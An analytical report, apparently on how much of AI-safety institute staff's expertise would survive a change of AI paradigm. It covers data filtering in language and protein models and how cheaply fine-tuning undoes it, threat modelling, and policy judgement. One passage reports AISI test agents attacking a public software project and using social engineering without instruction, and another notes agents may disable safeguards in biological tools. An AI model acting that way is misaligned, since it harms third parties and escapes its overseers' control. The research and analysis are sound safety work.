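AISI has studied training-data filtering in both language models and protein models, which gives a rough test of how far this knowledge transfers. Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data so that a model never learns it. This safeguard matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because users can often remove other safeguards easily. Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

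In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of filtering language models' training data. Seven of the ten authors worked at AISI. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full collection of text and some on versions without documents related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier, trained partly on experts' labels, then decided which of them to keep. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. The team tested the models on multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, then fine-tuned them on relevant text to see whether the knowledge came back.

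Filtering greatly reduced what the models knew about the dangerous subject without visibly harming their other abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) applied data filtering to models that learn from protein sequences. Seven of the twelve authors worked at AISI, but none of the twelve had worked on the earlier study. They trained 23 models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a public collection of about 50 million sequences or on versions of it with some or all viral proteins removed. They measured how well each model filled in missing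 letters in a sequence, predicted the effect of a change to a protein, and predicted which parts of a folded protein touch.

Filtering made the larger models worse at all three tasks on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. But after fine-tuning on the missing sequences, the models caught up with unfiltered models of the same size on the two tasks that the team retested. Fine-tuning even the largest model cost less than $80 in computing time.

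The language-model result sounds much better, but that may be mostly because of how the two teams described their findings. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker with suitable text could also undo the filtering in the earlier language models for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had found that filtering clearly beat weaker safeguards. Stephen Casper of AISI went further in a University of Oxford press release (2025), saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". If Maiwald and colleagues are right, that claim was too strong. The dollar cost to an attacker is a better measure of a safeguard, and it works for any model that people can fine-tune.

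### What carried over

The design of the experiment carried over almost unchanged. Both teams trained filtered and unfiltered models from scratch, tested them on the filtered subject and on others, and then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues used standard training methods. Their training task, filling in hidden letters, comes from BERT, a 2018 English-language model, and many language-model developers use the same optimiser. To estimate the cost of computing in dollars, the team assumed a level of chip efficiency and checked it against Meta's measurements for its Llama 3 language models.

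The precautions were familiar too. Language-model testers worry that test questions have leaked into the training data, and the protein team searched its training data for near-copies of its test proteins and deleted them. The work also shared a common weakness of language-model research. Training from scratch is expensive, so the team could afford to train each model only once, and some of the differences between model sizes could be due to chance.

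Deciding what to remove required different knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues could start from a list of words, while Maiwald and colleagues used biologists' classification of viruses, official lists of dangerous pathogens and a search for similar sequences in other organisms. The search was important because more than four in five of the sequences that the broadest filter removed came from entries with no viral label. Someone who knew only how to filter text would probably have missed them. Exam questions were no use for testing these models, so the team compared the models' predictions with laboratory measurements. This could show only that a model had lost ability on viral proteins, because nobody has a benchmark that measures how much such a loss reduces danger.

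Expectations from language models were right about half the time. Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that removing medical material from language models' training data worked better on larger models. Filtering also worked better on larger protein models. As these grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting changes to viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins. The protein team had also expected larger models to relearn the missing material from fewer tokens, but they needed more because they had further to catch up. The amount needed also grew with model size relative to the original training data, contrary to what Rathi and Radford had found.

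This is good evidence that a method can move from language models to another kind of system, but weaker evidence that a person can. The teams had no members in common, and the protein team included people from Oxford's statistics and chemistry departments and from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. AISI also worked with SecureBio on the test that AISI describes in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). AISI's advert for the Biological Models scientist requires machine learning and biology but lists familiarity with AI safety frameworks as optional. AISI seems to think a biologist who can train models will learn the safety work faster than a safety researcher would learn the biology.

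The protein study is also an easy test because its models are transformers that predict missing letters. A robot that learned by trial and error would differ much more from anything most of the staff have trained.

General-purpose models may make some of this new expertise less necessary. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the company says that an internal model matched or beat specialised models on many protein-design tasks, and that researchers could direct it in ordinary language. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates for the laboratory tests. Predicting a complete protein structure also remained a weakness. But if general models take over the work, staff will be testing protein design through a text interface again.

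### Interpretability when the internals change

Interpretability tools differ in how much they assume about a network. A probe is a simple formula that tries to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers, and if it succeeds, the network must contain information about that fact. Maiwald and colleagues used one to predict whether two parts of a protein touch:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁a₁ + … + βₖaₖ

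Here p is the probability of contact, and each a is an attention weight, which measures how much the model draws on one letter when it processes another. The formula in AISI's HiBayES software has the same form. The team fitted the β values on only 20 proteins and then tested the probe on 2,806 others. The formula can't be used with a model such as Falcon Mamba, which has no attention weights.

A probe can use other internal numbers instead, since every neural network has some. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tried several tools for studying transformers on Mamba and RWKV, two language-model designs without attention, and found that most of them worked. If models stopped using attention, tools that look only at attention would be useless, but staff would keep much of the rest, along with the habit of checking whether an apparent discovery is real. A model that reasoned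 in lists of numbers would be harder to test, because testers would want the tools to replace the written reasoning they had lost, which the tools can't yet do reliably.

Many language-model researchers use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal numbers as a much longer list with only a few entries active at a time, in the hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise. IBM's *AI starts to explain itself in drug discovery labs* reports that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied one to a protein model and found entries that matched known protein families and functions. The mathematics is the same for both kinds of model, but interpreting the protein model's entries takes knowledge of biology, whereas a researcher can work out what an entry in a chatbot means by reading the sentences that activate it.

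Staff would need interpretability more for a system with no text interface, because testers couldn't question it. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is also a transformer, and a person can look at the video clips that activate an entry. If a system kept learning, staff would have to keep refitting their probes on many copies of it.

Few of the jobs that AISI advertises seem to depend heavily on these tools, since only the Model Transparency advert mentions them.

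### Scaling rules and a system that never stops learning

Researchers at Baidu showed in 2017 that error falls in a regular way as training data grows, in image and speech recognition as well as in language. A simple version of the rule is

E = c + aD⁻ᵇ

where E is the error, D is the amount of data, c is the error that no amount of data removes, and a and b are numbers that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If b is 0.1, ten times as much data cuts the removable part of the error by about 21 per cent. An engineer who moved to robots or proteins would have to estimate a and b again, but would know how to do it.

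The rule assumes that a model trains once on a fixed set of examples. Suppose a continual learner instead sees a million examples a day and forgets each after 100 days. By day 1,000 it has seen ten times as much data as by day 100, so the rule predicts a 21 per cent fall in the removable error. But the learner still remembers only 100 million examples and hasn't improved. The rule could also underestimate progress, since an agent that chose what to practise might learn faster than one that met examples at random. Staff who used the rule to forecast a continual learner's abilities could be confidently wrong in either direction.

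The usual estimate of computing has the same weakness. Engineers calculate that a training run takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes two operations per parameter, and working out the correction takes about four. The largest of AISI's protein models had about 3 billion parameters and trained on 315 billion tokens, which gives roughly 6 × 10²¹ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, a threshold nearly 1,800 times as high. The formula works for a protein model, but the threshold doesn't measure whether the model could help design a toxin. A continual learner keeps training after release, so D keeps growing, and an official would first have to decide when to stop counting.

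### People who learned on language models

Critics could fairly say that many of the institutes' younger staff have never known machine learning without language models. Somebody who entered the field in 2023 could have built a career on fine-tuning models that others had trained, and would judge what is normal by that work. A large language model's error usually falls fairly smoothly during training, but the score of a robot learning by trial and error can swing wildly even when nothing is wrong. A newcomer from language models might see those swings and spend days looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

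Training courses give some support to this view. AISI's Model Transparency advert mentions MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, as useful background. MATS participants work on projects with individual mentors, so there is no common syllabus to measure. ARENA, a London course for people who want technical jobs in AI safety, had four main chapters in its 2025 materials, on the fundamentals of neural networks, the interpretability of transformers, reinforcement learning and the evaluation of language models. Two were mainly about language models, and the reinforcement learning chapter ended with an exercise on one, so language models probably made up between a half and two-thirds of the course. However, the chapters differ in length, and the institutes don't publish how many of their staff took the course.

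The opposite view is that the core of the subject is stable and quick to relearn. ARENA spends about a week on the fundamentals, although its students already know mathematics and programming. Most of the machine learning in the protein study would be familiar to a language-model engineer. Relearning is also becoming easier. Maiwald and colleagues used language models to code, debug and check their results, and an engineer new to robotics could get the same kind of help.

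The critics are mostly describing a gap in coverage rather than a loss of retention. If robots become important, an engineer who never learned to train one will have a gap in her knowledge, but what she knows about overfitting and fair comparisons will still apply, even if every example she has seen was a chatbot. The critics are right about her expectations, such as how long training should take or how a healthy run looks, which take months of practice to rebuild.

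### Retention in each case

These ranges are judgements and exclude the ordinary ageing of expertise. The column for specialised scientific models has the best evidence because AISI has worked on such models. Knowledge of large-scale training scores lower in that column than in the one for changed internals, since scientific models are usually small enough to train without most of it.

| Part | Weight | Changed internals | No text interface | Specialised scientific model | Continual learner |
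|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation and generalisation | 25% | 95–100% | 90–100% | 90–100% | 65–90% |
| Experimental method | 25% | 95–100% | 90–100% | 85–95% | 60–85% |
| Large-scale training and compute | 20% | 75–95% | 65–90% | 50–80% | 50–80% |
| Interpretability | 15% | 40–75% | 40–75% | 45–75% | 30–65% |
| Rules of thumb | 15% | 50–80% | 30–60% | 40–70% | 15–50% |
| **Whole skill** | | **75–90%** | **70–90%** | **65–85%** | **50–75%** |

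General machine-learning knowledge carries over least to the continual learner, because much of it assumes that training ends. Prompting and evaluation skills carried over least to the specialised scientific model, but machine-learning knowledge depends little on words. The top of the range is for a language model that updates itself, and the bottom is for an agent that learns only from its own experience.

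A team's mix of skills matters most if the internals of AI systems change. In that case, retention of machine-learning expertise would fall to between 65 and 85 per cent for a team with 40 per cent of that expertise in interpretability.

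## Threat modelling and policy judgement

A model that finds a hidden flag in 12 of 40 runs succeeds about 30 per cent of the time, but a minister needs to know whether it puts hospitals in danger. Answering that takes threat modelling, which means working out who would attack a hospital, how they would do it and how much the model would help them. It then takes policy judgement to decide what to tell the minister and what to ask of the developer. Both seem to be the least specialised work institute staff do, since police forces and regulators were doing it long before chatbots existed.

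### A cyber attack as a chain of steps

A threat model describes who could cause what harm, by which steps, and where AI would help. AISI develops its hacking scenarios with government cyber experts, including the National Cyber Security Centre. Staff then list the abilities an AI model would need in each scenario, estimate how skilled a person would have to be to draw them out, and look for those most likely to be bottlenecks.

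Suppose a criminal gang wants to steal a hospital's patient records and demand money for them. It has to learn about the hospital, get into one of its computers, move from there to the machines that hold the records, and copy the records out. If each p is the chance of success at one step, given that the gang has managed the earlier ones, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

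With chances of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, P is 0.018, or about one attack in 55. An AI tool that made the gang's research perfect would raise p₁ to 1 but P only to 0.02. A tool that raised p₃, the chance of moving through the network, from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise P to 0.09, five times its original value. Perfect help with a step can multiply P by at most 1/p, where p is that step's chance of success. This limit is 10 for moving through the network, which is the bottleneck, and about 1.1 for the research.

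These figures are invented, but researchers make similar estimates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) breaks six kinds of attack into phases and treats moving through the network and taking the data out as the bottlenecks where AI matters most. For an attack that takes over an organisation's whole network, multiplying the estimates for each phase gives a success rate of 0.084. The paper's main estimates of harm instead use 0.60 for the same rate, based on how a model of Claude Mythos Preview's ability performs on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network. The paper leaves this sevenfold gap as an open question. The simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one with security staff watching, or the estimates for each phase may be too low.

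Experts disagree widely about how much today's language models help hackers, even though these are the systems they know best. A new paradigm would add to this uncertainty, but staff would lose less settled knowledge than their job titles suggest.

The chain also leaves things out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a similar method and lists several weaknesses. The method treats every step as a success or a failure, although a step can partly succeed, as when an attacker gets in but leaves evidence. AI that helps an attacker plan may improve every step at once. For an institute facing a new kind of AI, the most serious weakness is that the model omits attacks nobody has thought of.

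### The world and the help

A threat modeller can split each chance of success into two factors:

p = b × u

Here b is the chance that the attacker manages the step without AI, and u is the factor by which AI raises it. For moving through the hospital's network, b was 0.1 and u was 5. The b values depend on facts such as how hospitals connect their computers, how patient the gangs are and how often somebody notices an intruder, which don't change immediately when someone invents a new kind of AI. The u values describe how much a particular kind of AI helps, so they need new estimates when the AI changes.

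Most knowledge of the b values is domain expertise in hacking, chemistry or biology. A virologist learns over many years which laboratory steps usually fail, what equipment they need and which orders would make a supplier suspicious. She learns hardly any of this from AI, so a change of paradigm doesn't make it wrong, but can make it irrelevant. When the new danger is a protein-design program, a network-security specialist at the institute still knows how gangs break into hospital networks, but that knowledge is little help in assessing the program.

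People outside the institutes also have a lot of domain expertise. AISI develops its threat models of crime with the Home Office, the police and national security staff, who would keep their expertise if AISI closed. This is reassuring for the government as a whole, but less so for AISI's own staff. They mainly offer the police an understanding of how AI helps criminals, which is the expertise most likely to become outdated if the technology changes.

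*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates "uplift", where AI helps a person to attack, from "autonomy", where AI carries out the whole attack. A chat assistant that advises a novice raises the novice's chance of success at some steps, but the novice still has to do the work. An agent does the work itself, so the number of attacks no longer depends on how many people are available. A gang with time for 10 attacks a year and a 9% success rate would expect about one success, while a gang whose agents made 1,000 attempts at a 2% success rate would expect 20.

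In a few years, staff have had to move from thinking about assistants to thinking about agents, while language models remained dominant. Their knowledge of the form that AI help takes therefore goes out of date quickly even without a change of paradigm, and such a change would cause only some of the loss.

### A scientific model that helps experts

Threat models for biological weapons have focused on novices, and good evidence supports that focus for chatbots. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI found non-experts using AI models almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. AISI also found the models more helpful than people with doctorates at working out why an experiment had failed. Novices gain the most from such chatbots because the chatbots give them some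 of what experts already have.

Specialised biological tools mainly help people who are already experts. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that using these tools in complicated scientific work is widely thought to require deep expertise. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop the leading AI models. Its July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, distinguishes lowering the barriers to entry, which lets more people do what experts can already do, from raising the ceiling of harm, which lets experts do something new.

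A novice who wants to copy something known would gain little from a better design tool, because the steps in the chain that he can't do are in the laboratory. An expert with a good laboratory may be stuck on the design. The same tool could therefore have a u of about 1 for the novice and a much larger one for the expert.

A threat modeller moving from chatbots to design tools would have to change several habits. The usual baseline for a chatbot is what people can do using the internet, and AISI plans studies of this kind in which less skilled people attempt hacking tasks. The baseline for a design tool would be the best software that experts already have. Far fewer experts are available to recruit for a study, and some would be reluctant to show what they could do. The modeller would also think more about states and well-funded groups and less about lone amateurs, so intelligence reports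 would be more useful and experiments on volunteers less useful.

Her knowledge of laboratories and suppliers would still apply, though. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may ignore or disable safeguards built into biological tools, and points to other places to stop an attacker, such as the checks that suppliers make on DNA orders. Those checks matter whether the design came from a chatbot, a protein model or a person, although some of them have already missed toxins rewritten with protein-design software.

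Threat models for biological tools may also need to include novices as well as experts. RAND suggests that language-model agents could lower the expertise that the tools require, and the Forum expects agents to choose tools, run them and explain the results. The Forum's brief covers only risks from combining its members' kind of AI with biological tools, so it barely addresses an expert who downloads a tool and uses it without such AI.

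People who don't test language models can assess biological tools. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommended that AISI's parent department regularly assess the full range of these tools, using scientific literature and expert advice, and that AISI help fund and carry out research into safeguards. Under that arrangement, a change from chatbots to scientific models would barely affect the people who do the threat modelling.

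### Systems that act without being asked

A misuse model starts with a person who wants to do harm, so it fits badly when nobody intended the harm. In July 2026, for example, agents in AISI's tests attacked a public software project without instructions to do so. AISI concluded that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside research settings, as well as from people who misuse public models. With such agents, staff have no recognisable criminal motive to analyse and no gang whose patience or budget they could estimate.

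AISI had already borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries for these risks. One is fault tree analysis, which starts with an accident and works backwards through whatever would have to go wrong. If several things must all happen, their chances multiply. If any one of them is enough, and they are independent, the combined chance is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

where a and b are the separate chances. Suppose an agent exceeds its instructions in 5 per cent of runs because of a faulty brief and in 3 per cent out of sheer persistence. The combined chance is about 8 per cent, which is close to the share of AISI's runs in which agents misbehaved. If the network is open and staff miss half of the cases, the chance of harm is about 4 per cent a run. Network controls that fail one time in 20 would cut it to 0.2 per cent. Apart from the 8 per cent, the figures are invented, but the method shows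 why engineers like to have several barriers.

Analysts use another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to look for accidents in which every part worked as designed. They ask who is supposed to control a system, what those people can see, and whether their idea of how it behaves is still correct. This method suits what happened at AISI better than a search for broken parts, because staff had allowed the internet access on purpose.

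Neither method depends on words, so both would work for a robot that learned by trial and error or for a system that kept learning after release. But staff may include barriers in the analysis that do depend on words, such as a written instruction not to deceive people or a second language model that reads the first one's messages. AISI already plans research on models whose reasoning nobody can read, so its staff have begun to think about losing one of these barriers. With a robot they would lose both, and would have to rely on fences, limits on movement and people watching.

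### Turning measurements into decisions

Policy judgement means turning uncertain measurements into advice or enforcement. AISI lists among its activities briefing policymakers, turning its findings into shared standards, and working with developers to fix problems. Staff at the EU's AI Office also enforce the law.

Part of the reasoning is simple enough to write down. Suppose an official has to decide whether to ask a developer to delay a release. Let q be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm if a dangerous model comes out, and C the cost of the delay. Asking for the delay is worthwhile when

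q > C/H

If a harm would be 20 times as large as the cost of a precaution, a 5 per cent chance of the harm is enough to justify the precaution. This calculation isn't specific to language models. But to estimate that chance, an official has to judge what a model's success rate on a test means outside the test, and she does this partly from experience of earlier models.

Recruiters seem to think the skill is general. CAISI advertised for a social scientist to manage its partnerships with AI developers and the delivery of its technical guidelines. Applicants needed experience of negotiating formal partnerships, overseeing the drafting of legal documents and reaching consensus on controversial questions "at the technological frontier". The qualifications don't include experience of AI. The European Commission wants its legal officers for the AI Office to know about legal problems related to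 AI and to have worked on EU digital, competition or product safety law, including investigations or audits. A lawyer who has investigated unsafe toys already knows how to request documents, assess a company's defence and build a case that survives an appeal.

Article 70(3) of the EU AI Act supports the same view. It lists the expertise that each member state must ensure its national authorities have among their permanent staff. The version on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70* page has seven items. The right-hand column below is a judgement of how much a new kind of AI would change each one.

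| Required expertise | Effect of a new kind of AI |
|---|---|
| AI technologies | Large |
| Data and data computing | Moderate, since the data may be video or proteins instead of text |
| Personal data protection | Small, unless systems keep learning from their users |
| Cybersecurity | Small |
| Fundamental rights | Small |
| Health and safety risks | Moderate if the new systems are robots |
| Existing standards and legal requirements | Moderate, because some standards would need rewriting |

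Only the first item is specifically about AI, and it doesn't mention language models or any other kind of AI. Member states must review these requirements every year and update them if necessary, which gives them a chance to notice changes in the technology.

This is weaker evidence about the AI Office than it looks. Legislators write in general terms so that a law will last, and a list of required expertise doesn't show what staff have learned. The national authorities also deal mostly with AI in particular products and services, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* describes countries naming their authorities late and mostly choosing existing regulators. Many of these officials will have come from data protection or product safety and will have little experience with language models.

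### Rules of thumb that officials may not know they have

Experienced officials also learn what usually happens in AI, which so far has been what happens with language models. The AI Security Institute says it primarily evaluates general-purpose language models, and its trends report concentrates on those released between 2022 and October 2025. An official who learned from results like these has seen less than four years of one technology. She may have picked up at least four rules of thumb from it, which she would probably call common sense.

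One assumption is that only a few developers matter. An official who believes this keeps in close touch with a handful of companies and can learn most of what she needs from them. Specialised scientific models are an exception, and systems with no text interface or continual learners might be too. A sign that the assumption was failing would be worrying results appearing in papers by people the institute had no agreement with. She could also check it by counting, every six months, how many of the most capable systems in each dangerous field came from developers outside the agreements.

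Officials also expect new systems to be announced. A language model usually has a name and a release date, and institutes plan their testing around its announcement. A continual learner would change without a release, so its abilities might grow under the same name. Staff could detect this by repeating an identical test every month, with enough runs in each round. If a system's success rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent, two rounds of 40 independent runs each would show a statistically significant difference only about two times in three. With 100 runs in each round, they would show one about 95 per cent of the time. Announcements are already an unreliable guide for language models, since the agents in AISI's July incident were running in configurations that the public couldn't use.

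The EU's threshold for systemic risk and officials' expectations both rest on the belief that capability rises with computing power. Protein models, which fall far below the threshold, are the clearest exception, and a small continual learner could become another by improving with use. The warning sign would be a system that beat much larger ones on a dangerous task while using little computing power.

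The Act partly allows for this. Under recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk after weighing criteria such as its training data, number of users, autonomy and the tools it can use. But these rules apply only to general-purpose models. The definition that accompanies the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. An official who recognised that computation was a bad guide to a protein model's danger could therefore still have no power under these rules to act on it.

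The fourth rule is that open models, which anyone can download, are a few months behind the best closed ones. Ministers can use this gap to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare after a closed model acquires a dangerous ability. In hacking, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, whereas the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An official who still used the 2025 figure would overestimate the time ministers have by two or three months, even though the paradigm hasn't changed.

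For biological tools, the gap may not exist. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many of them are openly available, so the first tool with a dangerous ability could be downloadable by anybody, which would show that the rule had failed. A continual learner would break the rule differently, because a copy that was six months behind when someone downloaded it might catch up by itself. To see either change, an institute would need a dated record of which system first passed each test and whether it was open.

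One reason to think this is a small matter is that there are only a few such rules, and an official given a list could unlearn them in an afternoon. They also took much less time to learn than negotiating, drafting or running an investigation. The Commission's call for staff includes specialists in forecasting and horizon scanning, whose job should include questioning assumptions like these.

A rule of thumb can stop working without anyone noticing. A jailbreaker whose trick fails finds out within minutes because the model refuses, but an official who wrongly assumes she would have heard about any dangerous system gets no such correction, because hearing nothing is also what she would expect if she were right. AISI's July incident is a small example. Before it, AISI says, it wasn't clear that testers needed to tell models not to use social engineering (tricking people into helping) if the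 models had already been through alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend. This was a reasonable lesson from earlier models, but nobody discovered that it was out of date until the incident.

An official who trusts a rule that has failed unnoticed can therefore be worse off than one who never learned it. Retention doesn't capture this harm, because it counts a useless skill as zero. The hidden part of policy judgement accounts for little learning time, but a mistake in it could affect the advice that a whole government receives. Other regulators have had the same problem, including nuclear regulators whose rules developed around one type of reactor.

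### Retention in each case

As with the other skills, these ranges are judgements and leave out ordinary ageing. In threat modelling, knowledge of the world gets half the weight because it takes the longest to learn.

| Threat modelling | Weight | Changed internals | No text interface | Specialised scientific model | Continual learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers, targets and laboratories | 50% | 95–100% | 40–95% | 60–80% | 90–100% |
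| Methods for breaking harm into steps | 20% | 95–100% | 85–95% | 80–95% | 60–90% |
| How AI helps | 30% | 80–95% | 15–40% | 15–40% | 30–75% |
| **Whole skill** | | **90–100%** | **40–80%** | **50–70%** | **65–90%** |

Knowledge of the world scores below 100 per cent only because some of it would be irrelevant to the new danger. For systems without a text interface, the top of the range assumes a hacking program that learned by trial and error, to which nearly all of the cyber specialists' knowledge would apply. The bottom assumes a robot, for which knowledge of hacking or virology would not help much. The figures for the scientific model assume that half of the staff's domain expertise is in chemistry and biology, and that all of that half would stay useful, along with between a fifth and three-fifths of the rest. For a team made up only of biologists, the skill as a whole would keep 70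 to 80 per cent of its value.

| Policy judgement | Weight | Changed internals | No text interface | Specialised scientific model | Continual learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, negotiation and government | 45% | 95–100% | 85–100% | 65–90% | 75–95% |
| Weighing uncertain evidence | 30% | 95–100% | 80–95% | 75–95% | 60–85% |
| Rules of thumb about AI | 25% | 60–85% | 25–60% | 10–30% | 20–50% |
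| **Whole skill** | | **85–95%** | **70–90%** | **55–75%** | **55–80%** |

Knowledge of law and negotiation loses the most value with the scientific model because the EU's strongest powers and the existing agreements with developers might not cover it. The weight on rules of thumb is the least certain number in the table. If rules of thumb made up half of what an official knew, and the other two parts a quarter each, retention for the scientific model would be about 15 percentage points lower, at 40 to 60 per cent. Those weights may describe someone who joined an institute straight from an AI company better than they describe a career civil servant.

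## What happened to experts when earlier technologies changed

The retention ranges so far rest on reasoning about what each skill depends on, and earlier changes of technology offer a loose check on that reasoning. The closest comparisons are scientists who moved to new subjects, language researchers whose field changed when ChatGPT arrived, security researchers who went from attacking image software to attacking chatbots, and a nuclear regulator that had to prepare for unfamiliar reactors.

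### Scientists who change subject

Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues measured what scientists lose by moving in *The pivot penalty in research*, which *Nature* published in 2025. They studied about 26 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2020 and nearly 2 million US patents. For each paper, they compared the journals a scientist cited in it with the journals the same scientist had cited over the previous three years. The size of the move, or pivot, is

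pivot = 1 − (a · b)/(|a| |b|)

where a lists how often the new paper cites each journal, and b does the same for the earlier papers. As with Gathmann and Schönberg's distances between German occupations, 0 means an identical mix and 1 means nothing in common. If a virologist has always cited two journals equally, and her next paper cites one of them and a new one equally, her pivot is 0.5.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Scientists who had barely moved from their earlier research produced hits 7.4 per cent of the time. The rate fell steadily with distance, to 2.2 per cent for those who had moved furthest. Patents showed the same pattern. The penalty for moving has grown over the past five decades. Preprints (papers posted online before a journal has accepted them) were also less likely to reach a journal if the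 scientists who wrote them had moved a long way.

One objection is that scientists may change subject because their old work is going badly. To test this, Hill and colleagues looked at events that the scientists hadn't chosen. When a journal retracted a paper, scientists who had built on it moved further from their old work than comparable scientists did, and the impact of their papers fell. The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers from many fields. Papers about it were cited far more than others, but authors whose earlier work was furthest from the topic still did worse than those whose earlier work was close to it.

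Cited journals are a better measure of how far AI testers move between fields than Gathmann and Schönberg's broad tasks are. A tester who moved from chatbots to protein models would start citing biology journals, so her pivot would be large. The measure would probably understate a move to robots, because researchers on robots and chatbots publish at many of the same machine-learning conferences.

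A hit rate measures success in a competition, so the ratio of 2.2 to 7.4, about 30 per cent, isn't the share of expertise that scientists kept when they changed fields. A virologist who turns to climate science competes with people who have studied the climate for twenty years, but a new kind of AI might have few such veterans, and government testers could be among the first people to examine it. The testers also need only to judge competently whether a system is dangerous, not to rank in the top 5 per cent, and Hill and colleagues didn't measure how often scientists who moved did competent work.

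Citations also depend on reputation and contacts, which a scientist mostly loses on entering a new field. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) helps separate these from skill because it covers applicants to PhD programmes, who have little reputation to lose. Applicants who wanted to change discipline still fared worse in admissions, but a recommendation letter from someone who published in the new discipline removed about three-quarters of the disadvantage. A letter doesn't make an applicant more skilled, so much of the disadvantage probably came from evaluators' doubts, though the evidence on letters is only suggestive. Some of those doubts were justified, because the applicants who changed discipline and got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

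The pivot studies mostly support the idea that people do worse the further they move from their own field, and that it would be unrealistic for an institute to expect its testers to do as well on protein models as on chatbots. The studies are better evidence of how much of a new field's required knowledge people have than of how much of their old knowledge stays useful. A scientist may struggle in a new field because she lacks other knowledge it requires, even if she has forgotten nothing and her old knowledge is still useful.

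### Language researchers after large models

The closest precedent for what a change of paradigm would mean for the institutes' staff is the experience of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that gets computers to handle human language. Before large language models, they built a separate program for each task, such as translating a sentence or deciding whether a review was favourable. Within a few years, one kind of model could do most of these tasks.

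For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 of these researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023, beginning around the time ChatGPT came out. About two-thirds worked in universities and the rest in industry. The team asked them to compare the field at the start of their careers with the present, sorted their answers into themes, and checked the themes against counts of citations and terms in the field's published papers.

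The interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an important new method appears, researchers apply it to every task they can think of, which is easy and not very prestigious. When the easy ideas run out, they turn to the method's flaws, and eventually someone finds a new method. Several interviewees put prompting in the first stage. One called it "pseudoscience" and said the same of feature engineering, an older craft in which researchers chose by hand which properties of a text a program should look at. Feature engineering became much less important when neural networks could find useful properties automatically. If the comparison is fair, prompting tricks are the latest in a series of skills that were valuable for one generation of methods.

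Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers from the same field about these years. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and tried it on problems his doctoral students had worked on. He thought he could reproduce one student's five years of work in a month. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that when ChatGPT arrived, the problems many researchers were working on disappeared in a day.

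The table sorts what the two groups of interviewees described. The middle column is a judgement, and some interviewees would dispute it.

| Skill or knowledge | What became of it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Building a program for one language task | Mostly lost | Doctoral students had to change their projects, and whole types of research stopped being practical in universities |
| Writing research software from scratch | Mostly lost, largely before ChatGPT | One interviewee had spent 90 per cent of the time rewriting other people's methods, and shared software then made this unnecessary |
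| Designing tests | Kept, and needed more often | Researchers worked on one grammatical test for about 20 years, while models now master new tests in years or months |
| Machine-learning fundamentals | Kept | A student who started her doctorate in 2023 made sure to learn them, so as not to specialise in a passing trend |
| Knowledge of particular languages and cultures | Kept | A Microsoft researcher in India turned to the cultural references that literal translation gets wrong |
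| Theories of grammar | Disputed | Some linguists left the field, while others use the models to test old questions about language |

As in the estimates for government testers, people's knowledge of methods for one kind of system lost most of its value, while their knowledge of testing and of the world kept most of it. The pattern also suggests that the estimates for evaluation may be slightly too pessimistic about a change this large. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) reached a compatible conclusion from an earlier episode. In 2005, very large statistical models that counted short sequences of words transformed machine translation, and many researchers felt left behind. Saphra and colleagues found that some problems outlived that change, including the shortage of good data for many uses and the difficulty of evaluating a system realistically.

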